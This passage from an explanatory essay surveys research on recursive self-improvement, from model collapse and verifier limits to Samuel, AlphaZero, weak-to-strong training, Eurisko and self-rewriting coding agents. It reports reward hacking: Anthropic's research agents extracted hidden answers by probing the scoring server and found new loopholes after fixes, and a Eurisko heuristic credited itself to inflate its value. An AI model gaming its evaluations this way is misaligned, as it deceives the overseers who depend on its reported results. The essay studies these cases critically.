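where I stands for mutual information. The model's information about the task can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. An outside signal S, such as the result of running a piece of code, adds a term to the right-hand side, I(X; S | Z(t)), which is whatever S reveals about the task beyond what the model already contains. Random numbers add no such term. As with Ashby's random source, they provide variety, and something else has to choose.

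Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation, and repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. In this closed loop, the judge accepted fewer of the same replies each round until it was rejecting nearly all of them, although each verdict looked reasonable on its own. Their remedy is a reference that doesn't change with the model. It need not be as strict as a mathematical proof, and a fixed list of criteria can be enough.

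*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why imitation gives a model no direction in which to improve. A new model that reproduces the old one's output perfectly is equivalent to it, and one that learns from a limited sample loses variety. In a simple mathematical version with N samples per round, each round removes on average a fraction 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse.

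Preventing it may take little outside information. In another simple model, Zenil and colleagues mix some real data into each round's training. No single round needs much, because the cumulative amount of correction is what matters. If real data makes up half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the original error shrinks towards zero, even though the share of real data does too. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains forever.

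Zenil and colleagues tested closed and open loops on a puzzle in which a program had to work out the hidden rule behind a sequence of zeros and ones. They took 48 rules from a collection of 11,250. Each rule generates a fixed sequence. The program saw eight bits of a sequence and had 14 rounds to work out the rule, and the researchers then scored it on 64 further bits. In the closed version, the program chose a rule that fitted the evidence, used it to predict another bit and treated that prediction as new evidence. In the two open versions, an independent source revealed the true value of one bit each round. One version picked the bit at random, and the other picked the bit on which the program's leading candidate rules disagreed most.

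| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later bits | Rules found, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own predictions | 0.538 | 1 |
| True bits at random positions | 0.990 | 42 |
| True bits the program asked for | 1.000 | 48 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the closed loop learned almost nothing. But the rule it chose agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, as did the rules in the open versions. A program that checked only its own consistency would not have detected the failure.

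This outcome was nearly inevitable, because identifying one rule among 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits and the program started with eight. The "verifier" also gave the program correct answers, whereas a verifier usually just accepts or rejects proposals. The experiment clearly illustrates the data-processing inequality, but it is weak evidence about systems that start with enough information.

A companion experiment in the same paper is relevant to those systems. The researchers showed their programs only the first 16 bits of each sequence, but let them search through longer and longer candidate rules. A method that averaged the predictions of all the rules that fitted reached an accuracy of 0.748 on the next 64 bits. The extra computing made the existing information usable without adding any. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list containing a single 1 among many zeros. If the list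 has 1,024 entries, it contains all ten bits of information about the position of the 1 from the start, but a reader with time to check only half of the entries gets 5.5 bits on average.

Whether a loop counts as closed also depends on where one draws its boundary. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a chess program that contains the rules and plays against itself is a closed system. Li and colleagues would call it open, because the rules decide who won and the learning part of the program cannot change them. Such a program can become very strong without learning any new facts about the world, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are good.

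Language models show a similar effect. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with four billion adjustable numbers invented its own exercises, and an interpreter, a program that runs code, supplied the right answers. Training on these exercises roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a new exam. The model could already reach the answers by reasoning at length, and it learned to give them directly. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports shrinking gains, even though checking answers cost nothing. On the easier problems, the share a model could solve within eight attempts rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, and the gain shrank in all four training runs. Two rounds are too few to show where the process would stop, but a good verifier doesn't guarantee that improvement will accelerate.

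A model that criticises its own answers, with nothing to check them against, seems to stop making progress sooner. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models from three companies revised their work ten times. The amount of change per revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round led the models to make larger changes again. Smaller revisions could also mean that the answers were nearly finished, so this measure alone can't establish that the models were stuck.

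### No perfect test for improvement

An open loop needs a verifier, but no verifier can be perfect for every possible program. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a verifier that compares an old program with a proposed replacement, and must always reach a verdict, cannot accept every improvement and reject everything else. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

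For the proof, suppose that a program is good if it stops and prints 1, and that the old program prints 0. The replacement runs the verifier on itself, then prints 0 if the verifier accepts it and 1 if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts the replacement, it has accepted a program no better than the old one, and if it rejects the replacement, it has rejected an improvement. To run the verifier on itself, the replacement needs its own text, and a classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain this. The argument works for any measure of quality that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program scores higher than another.

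Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the theorem. Requiring only one improvement in a list of proposals doesn't help, because the list can consist of the contrary program and copies of the old one. Letting the verifier toss coins and make mistakes up to a third of the time doesn't help either, since a slower program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and recover a definite verdict. Hiding the verifier makes the contrary program harder to write, but that program still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that consults a person.

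Ordinary engineering limits restore the guarantee. Suppose the verifier runs each program for a fixed time, considers a fixed number of proposals and limits the time spent producing each one. It can then try them all and return one that beats the old program, if there is one. The contrary program no longer causes a problem, because it would have to run the whole verifier inside itself and would exceed its time limit. However, the guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit, which may differ from what people wanted to improve.

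That difference can grow from round to round. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each has a higher timed score but a lower true score than the last. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to get any credit. Each replacement solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another. After five rounds, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, and the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. No program in the series tries to deceive the verifier. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

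A system can instead require a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine. It never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that any verifier of this kind must miss infinitely many good ones.

None of these results depends on who wrote the verifier. Even a superhuman programmer could not write a perfect one, and an amateur with a time limit and a finite list of proposals gets the same guarantee as anybody else. The choice of what to measure is the more serious problem for the creator-limit claim. According to *Veritas* (2026), working self-improvement loops all select new versions with a program that existed before the loop started, such as a set of tests, so somebody had to write it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive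 Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% improved against a target that a machine could easily check, which suggests that creators prefer problems that come with a good test.

More rounds of self-improvement don't fix a poor test. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a self-improving loop as a process that removes the errors its verifier can detect and keeps those it can't. The school secretary's clash count has this weakness because it ignores missing lessons. A more skilled creator would have noticed the problem, but a teacher who can't program might have noticed it too.

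The creator also decides what the system may change. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates this limit from the quality of the search. The paper uses small programs made of seven logical operations, each AND, OR or XOR. A repair program that may change all seven can produce 2,187 different results. Trying them in a fixed order took 1,094 calls to the verifier on average, while a method that learned from each failure needed about ten. Both methods could find all 2,187 results and no others. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the operations, the number of possible results fell to 81, and no search method could find the rest.

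Wiener had noticed the same kind of limit in checkers programs that could reweigh a list of factors but not add to it. The creator does impose this limit, but removing it takes permission more than skill, because the secretary can let her system rewrite its whole text as easily as one part. The system then has more candidates to search. In Lu's example, trying candidates in order took 41 calls on average when four operations could be changed and 1,094 when all seven could.

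### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann started from manufacturing, where a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes and a factory is more complicated than its products, so complexity seems to decrease when one thing makes another. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over many generations some of their descendants have become far more complicated. Von Neumann wanted to explain this difference. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he was interested in reproduction mainly as a way to produce complex machines that could solve real scientific and engineering problems.

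In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, John von Neumann (1966) proposed that there is "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative". Below that size, an automaton (a self-operating machine) can build only simpler ones. Above it, an automaton can build others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become explosive. By complication he meant roughly what a machine has the potential to do, though he admitted that he had no precise definition. He presented the theory in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and the philosopher Arthur Burks completed the book after his death.

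His design for getting past the threshold combines a machine that can build whatever a tape describes with a tape that describes the machine. The machine follows the tape as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the offspring. If the tape also describes another device, the offspring will have that device and pass it on. The machine therefore doesn't have to understand itself to reproduce or to have more capable descendants, but the added description has to come from somewhere, such as a random change, an outside designer or the machine's own calculations.

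*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* defines a rank for things that produce other things and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, unless the parent is above a certain threshold. The rank measures the ability to keep reproducing, not intelligence, so a line of machines could copy itself forever without getting better at anything. The threshold is also very low for software, because in many programming languages a program that prints its own text fits on a line or two, which even an inexperienced programmer can copy.

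Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that language models face a similar threshold. They propose that a system can keep improving itself without help only if it has what they call introspection, the ability to form and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is changing and to simulate how that part works. They show that programs with this ability are possible by using Kleene's theorem to construct one, and they judge that current language models have only a partial form of it.

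Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. It rests on an analogy with self-reproducing machines, and they offer no way to measure how far a model is from the threshold. Introspection may also be unnecessary. Evolution improved organisms that had no idea how they worked. In the secretary's script, the model can read every line of the harness it rewrites, so its description of that part is already complete. It has no comparable view of its own billions of numbers, but training can improve those without anyone knowing what each one does.

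If such a threshold exists, it applies to the seed, so the creator would have to meet it only once. Meeting it could take great skill for someone building a model from scratch. Whether the secretary met it would depend on which model she chose to rent. Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code have begun to measure how capable that model has to be.

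## Experiments in which a system outperforms its programmer or teacher

Long before programs could rewrite their own code, researchers ran a simpler experiment. Someone mediocre at a task sets up a program to learn it, then checks whether the program becomes better at it than the person who programmed or taught it. It often does, which raises the question of what replaced the person's missing skill.

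### Samuel's checkers player

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after 8 or 10 hours of playing time on an IBM 704 computer, his program had learned to play checkers better than he did. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well.

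Samuel gave his checkers program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. It needed the sense of direction because a player with two kings against one can win from almost any position, so every move looks like a winning one and the program may move its kings about forever. Samuel solved this by lowering a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it, so that quicker wins scored higher. He also fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if he had made this value negative, the program would have become better and better at giving its pieces away.

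Samuel's program had 38 features to choose from, such as control of the centre and freedom to move, and used 16 at a time. Samuel didn't tell it how much weight to give each feature, or even whether the feature was good or bad. The program learned this by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck.

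Alpha had no direct measure of how good a position really was. Suppose it scores a position at 10, then plays on, looks several moves ahead and gets a score of 25. The second score is more reliable because it takes more of the game into account, so the first was probably too low, and the features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight. Alpha recorded how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set its weights accordingly. It moved any feature that repeatedly agreed least to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

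A program that corrects its scores against its own later scores is nearly a closed loop. Samuel saw that such a program could fail by basing its scores on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which would make them all agree. The fixed value of the pieces prevented this.

Samuel's checkers program played extremely badly in the first seven games of one test. During games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs who played against it called it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it seemed better than average. It still couldn't win with two kings against one if the lone king sat in a double corner. Samuel gave no score from games between himself and the program, so the claim that it outplayed him rests on his own judgement. Outplaying him was also a modest standard, since he admitted that experts used some concepts he couldn't define well enough to program.

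Samuel's skill as a programmer mattered much more. The routines that adjusted the weights took up only about 650 of roughly 6,800 instructions, but several early attempts at learning failed because he hadn't handled the program's sense of direction properly. In the first tests, bad moves by an opponent misled the program, and new features gained large weights on little evidence. Samuel had to diagnose each fault and change the design. He also wanted the program to invent its own features, but found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

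The program became famous in 1962, when it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. *Arthur Samuel* (McCarthy and Feigenbaum, 1990), an obituary by two leading AI researchers, still described Nealey as the state champion and fourth in the nation. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook later became the strongest at checkers, disputed this in a book excerpted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966, and he didn't play in the premier national events.

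Schaeffer checked the game with Chinook and found that it was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving anything up in return. The program later made a blunder that would have allowed a draw, but Nealey missed it. In a rematch of six games by post, Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

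Samuel's experiment therefore shows that a program can outplay its programmer, if the programmer is an ordinary player, but not that it could keep improving until it played at the top level. More practice could improve the program's weights but, as Wiener pointed out, not its list of features, which Samuel knew was incomplete.

### Learning Go and chess from self-play

Programmers had even less success at listing what matters in Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked well enough, so programs had to learn this knowledge themselves. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, first learned by imitating the moves of human experts and then improved by playing itself. In 2016, one version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games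 to one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without using human games. It started with random numbers in its neural network and played random moves. The network took in a board position and produced a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of who would win, v.

Before each move, the program explored 1,600 continuations, concentrating on those the network rated highly. This search produced a better set of move probabilities, π, because it could discover that a promising move led to trouble. At the end of the game, the rules determined the result, z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's numbers, θ, to reduce

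(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The last term keeps the numbers in the network from growing too large. The improved network then guided the next search, which produced still better moves to learn from. Samuel's program had also used looking ahead to correct itself. But AlphaGo Zero learned its own features and corrected its predictions against the results of finished games.

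After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate human games. That network played better at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but its training aimed at a lower standard of play, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

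The researchers listed all the knowledge of Go they had supplied. The program had the exact rules, including the legal moves and a way to score a finished game. Its input was laid out like the board, and its training used the fact that a position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. It had no opening moves, human strategy or advice about bad moves. It also lacked the rule, used in all earlier programs, against filling in its own safe spaces.

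A beginner can learn everything on that list, so the researchers' strength at Go did not limit the program. One of them, Fan Hui, was the European champion, but he worked on evaluating the program, and an earlier version of AlphaGo had already beaten him. The researchers' engineering skill did matter. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned from self-play and could use the rules of Go to determine the winner of every game without error, but they reached only a weak amateur level.

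A further test measured how much the network's design contributed. The researchers trained several networks on the same collection of games, so none had better information than the others. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one raised the program's Elo rating by over 600 points, and combining two separate networks into one added around 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 games in 100, so design choices that required no skill at Go greatly improved the program's play.

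In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. They used nearly the same settings for each game. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-written chess knowledge. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, even though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

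AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000, so AlphaZero played roughly as many games as 200 such people. Generating the games would have taken a single chip about five years, but DeepMind removed this limit on speed by using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

This was possible because a computer can play out a game exactly and judge the result correctly, which it can't do for most tasks. AlphaZero could try 44 million games because losing one had almost no consequences. A program can't practise running a school or treating patients by starting with random actions.

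### A model that beats the players it copies

A program that learns by imitation can sometimes outperform its teachers, even though AlphaGo Zero did better by not imitating people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in a record, without being given the board, the rules or any information about which players were good.

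The researchers trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training games. By the usual formula, a player with a lead of 450 to 500 points should score more than nine points in ten games. The third model didn't surpass the players it learned from.

Majority voting explains how a system can outperform its teachers. Suppose three players each find the best move in two of the same three positions, and each goes wrong in a different one. Every player scores two out of three, but in each position two of the three players choose the best move, so the majority scores three out of three.

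A model that imitates all three players learns that the best move has a probability of two thirds in each position. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it also scores two out of three on average. Programmers can change this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures favour the most likely move. At 0.25, odds of 2 to 1 become 16 to 1, so the model finds the best move about 94% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

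Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where every teacher contributes equally to every position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. Lowering the temperature makes the imitator favor the moves its teachers choose most often, as in a vote. The researchers' chess models fit this result, surpassing their teachers only at low temperatures. The improvement came largely from a few positions, presumably ones where any one weak player might blunder but most would not.

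A vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose each player has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two moves, independently of the others. A majority vote of three players is then right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 learned from the same bad book and make the same mistakes, their vote is right only 60% of the time. And if each player has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three independent players is right just 35.2% of the time.

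Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its training data lacked variety. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the weaker players' games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random errors. The 1500 players all lack some of the same knowledge, so no vote among them can supply it. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only three rating limits, so it can't exclude other explanations. For example, a small model playing without a board may have been near the limit of its own ability.

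The same mathematics applies to a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes makes random slips. A model that learns from that teacher's work can ignore the slips and do better, but it can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes every time, because that mistake looks like the right answer in the data. The researchers say that they removed errors and found no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Their method can raise a system to a standard that its teachers collectively almost reach, but it provides no way to improve further.

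### Strong students of weak teachers

In some experiments, the student is more capable than its teacher before training begins. OpenAI researchers studied this case because they expected people to have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable system.

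They first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained a large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They called their measure the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

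where the best possible score is that of the large model with correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 text-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it when the teacher was very weak, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

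The student can outperform its teacher because the labels don't have to teach it the skill. A large model has already learned a lot about language in earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which of its abilities the task requires. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. This is possible if the two models know different things, because the student can then learn from the teacher without losing what it already knew.

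With unlimited examples, a student could still learn to reproduce its teacher's answers exactly, including the mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. They also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

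Another of their experiments resembles recursive self-improvement. They had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on, instead of having the small model teach a very large one directly. The final student did much better on chess puzzles than with direct teaching, but the benefit was small on text tasks, and there was none on predicting preferences. Each student was a bigger model that OpenAI had already trained, so the chain also had a new source of ability at every step.

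The results may overstate how much a weak teacher can get out of a strong student. As Burns and colleagues point out, their large models were trained on a vast amount of human writing, which probably included examples of people doing these tasks well. A system that had to exceed all human performance would have no such examples to learn from.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Agents are models that can use tools and work through a long task without supervision. The skill being tested was research, at which the people who set up the experiment were experts.

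The teacher had half a billion adjustable numbers and the student four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97, which means the student almost matched a model trained on the correct answers. The work cost about $18,000.

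Each agent had its own workspace and could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared their findings on a forum. They didn't have the correct answers, but could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR as often as they liked. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost triple the human result, according to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing the steps of the research also made the agents less effective.

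Some of the methods they found are simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more complicated method reached 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student to give consistent verdicts regardless of the order of the two replies.

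The scores alone don't give a fair comparison between the agents and the researchers. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. And because the agents could test their predictions as often as they liked, part of their 0.97 score may come from methods that happened to suit that particular test.

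Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, which was still double the best human result. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and found no improvement beyond what chance could produce. They tested only a simple version of it, so it is still unclear whether the methods work on large models.

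The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether their score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on but predicted none of these methods. When they fixed one loophole, the agents found others.

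### What replaced the missing skill

In each of these experiments, the skill the creator lacked came from a signal that didn't depend on the creator's ability, from a learner that already had much of the ability, or from both. A learner that knows nothing can succeed with a good signal, but it needs a great many trials. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million games. A poor signal can be enough if the learner already knows a lot, as when a large model learns from a small one's mistaken labels. The chess models that copied weak players started with neither advantage, and their improvement stopped where the players made the same mistakes as one another.

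The school secretary's rented model and count of clashes give her both advantages, but she would be much worse than Samuel at working out why a run had gone wrong. These experiments are strong evidence that a creator needn't be good at the task. They are weak evidence that a creator needn't be good at building systems, because none of them had an amateur in charge.

The Anthropic project comes closest to testing the second claim, because the agents did better than experts at a kind of building. But people still chose the problem, designed the score and disqualified the entries that cheated. Wen and colleagues say that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. An amateur might save the same time, but would have had trouble recognising that an agent had raised its score by extracting the answers from the server.

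## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code

Samuel's checkers program could change its weights but not the procedure that changed them, so only Samuel could improve the way it learned. A program that rewrites its own code can, in principle, change that procedure too. If it can correct its creator's mistakes in design as well as in play, the creator's skill at building programs should matter much less. Early attempts went badly enough to help convince researchers of the bootstrap fallacy. Recent ones have gone much better, mainly because the programs can use language models that can already write code.

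### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, came to the problem through a program called AM, or Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new concepts. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the divisors of whole numbers and found the primes, which have only two divisors. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were worth having fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

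Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it reached. Its rules suited sets, but it had moved on to arithmetic. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, remarks that AI researchers usually stop working on a project after it has received attention, but Lenat tried to fix this one. His next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so that they could work on one another. A rule about when to generalise a mathematical idea could also apply to other rules.

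Getting this to work took a great deal of skill. AM had made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, so altering useful mathematics often produced more useful mathematics. Heuristics have no such ties to Lisp, and Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that the same kinds of change nearly always made a good heuristic useless or worse. He had to design a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts before small changes usually produced sensible results.

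In July 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in the national tournament of a futuristic naval wargame, in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled over a hundred pages. Most players built about twenty fast, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20, and it won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only a week or so before the tournament. After Eurisko won again, the organisers asked Lenat not to come back.

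Neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had ever played the game. He had talked to people about it and typed in 146 concepts by hand, from damage and acceleration to particular weapons. Eurisko then simulated some 10,000 battles, altering its fleets as it went. For example, it started with a value of 500 for energy guns and lowered this to 100 after many simulations in which ships with enough armour were immune to these guns.

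Eurisko ran overnight in Lenat's office. In the mornings he read the results, encouraged the ideas that looked fruitful and removed mistakes. Johnson quotes Lenat's estimate that the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", and his view that neither could have won alone. By Lenat's account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He spotted the rest, along with errors that the program would have taken far too long to correct. Nobody ran Eurisko without him for comparison. A player with an ordinary battle simulator would also have had a large advantage over people rolling dice at home, so it is unclear from the victories how much the program gained by rewriting its heuristics.

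Like the experiments with Go and chess, Eurisko is good evidence that a creator needn't be good at the task. It also shows how much its creator's other skills mattered. Lenat stored the program's control procedure in a form that the program could edit, hoping it would improve its own operation as well as its knowledge. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", and blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and models of learning.

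Eurisko also evaluated its own heuristics poorly. During one run, Lenat noticed that the recorded value of a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic did nothing except find the most highly valued concepts and enter its own name as their creator. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), concludes that Eurisko's practical success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive heuristics. Eurisko therefore lacked both a reliable source of good changes to its own code and a reliable way to verify them, and Lenat had to compensate for both.

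### Adding a language model

A clear numerical score can solve the second problem even if the changes are random. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, evolved learning algorithms from empty programs and found small neural networks along with a way to train them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an earlier case of searching directly over programs that learn. The project shows that a seed program can start with no skill if the search around it is good enough. But the researchers had built that search, and it did not rewrite itself.

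Language models helped with the first problem, because a model trained on a vast amount of code produces sensible changes far more often than random editing does. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with a short program that prompts a model for better versions of other programs and keeps the best. It then runs this program on its own code and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada note in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) that it produced several search strategies this way, including genetic algorithms, which combine parts of successful candidates. The new versions got better on average from round to round with GPT-4, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

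The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the idea to a complete coding agent. It tests each change on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would require a proof. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions so that it can return to one that looked unpromising at first. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, it raised its score from 14.2% to 30.7%. It used two commercial models without changing them, o3-mini to solve the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite the agent.

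Such experiments were expensive at first. Fu and colleagues put the cost of evolving an agent on another set of software problems at more than $22,000. They reduced the cost by having a model compare the code of rival agents before running any tests, and fully testing only the most promising. Starting from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, they reached 35.1% on Polyglot for about $150, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The expense therefore limited how many people could try the method more than how well it could perform.

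A better model made a larger difference than either method. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 50.8% on Polyglot before the system had rewritten anything, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. The agent then rewrote its harness by comparing its failures on several exercises, or by comparing its attempt at an exercise with that of an agent from another line of descent. It reached 93.3% without any change to the model. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the finished harness scored 96.9%. The original harness had evidently prevented the model from using much of its ability, and the model was able to fix the harness.

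### AIDE²

Of these experiments, AIDE² bears most directly on the creator's skill. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, reported it in September 2026. The experiment tests whether a research agent can get better at research, which is closer to self-improvement than getting better at programming exercises.

AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, an agent receives working code and a way to score it. The task might be to train a more accurate model, find a better solution to a programming contest puzzle or improve another agent's harness. The agent edits the code, sees the score and edits again until it has spent a fixed sum, which covers the model's fees and the cost of running the code. It then submits one of its solutions.

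In the outer loop, the code to be improved is the inner agent. A separate agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the best version so far. The rewritten agent then works through all the tasks. If its grade is higher than the best so far, it becomes the version that the outer loop edits next. The grade is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x_t)

where a is the agent, T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution it hands in for task t, and r is that solution's score on hidden data. The agent works from a different, public score and never sees the hidden one. The fixed budget matters too, because otherwise an agent could earn a higher grade simply by making more attempts.

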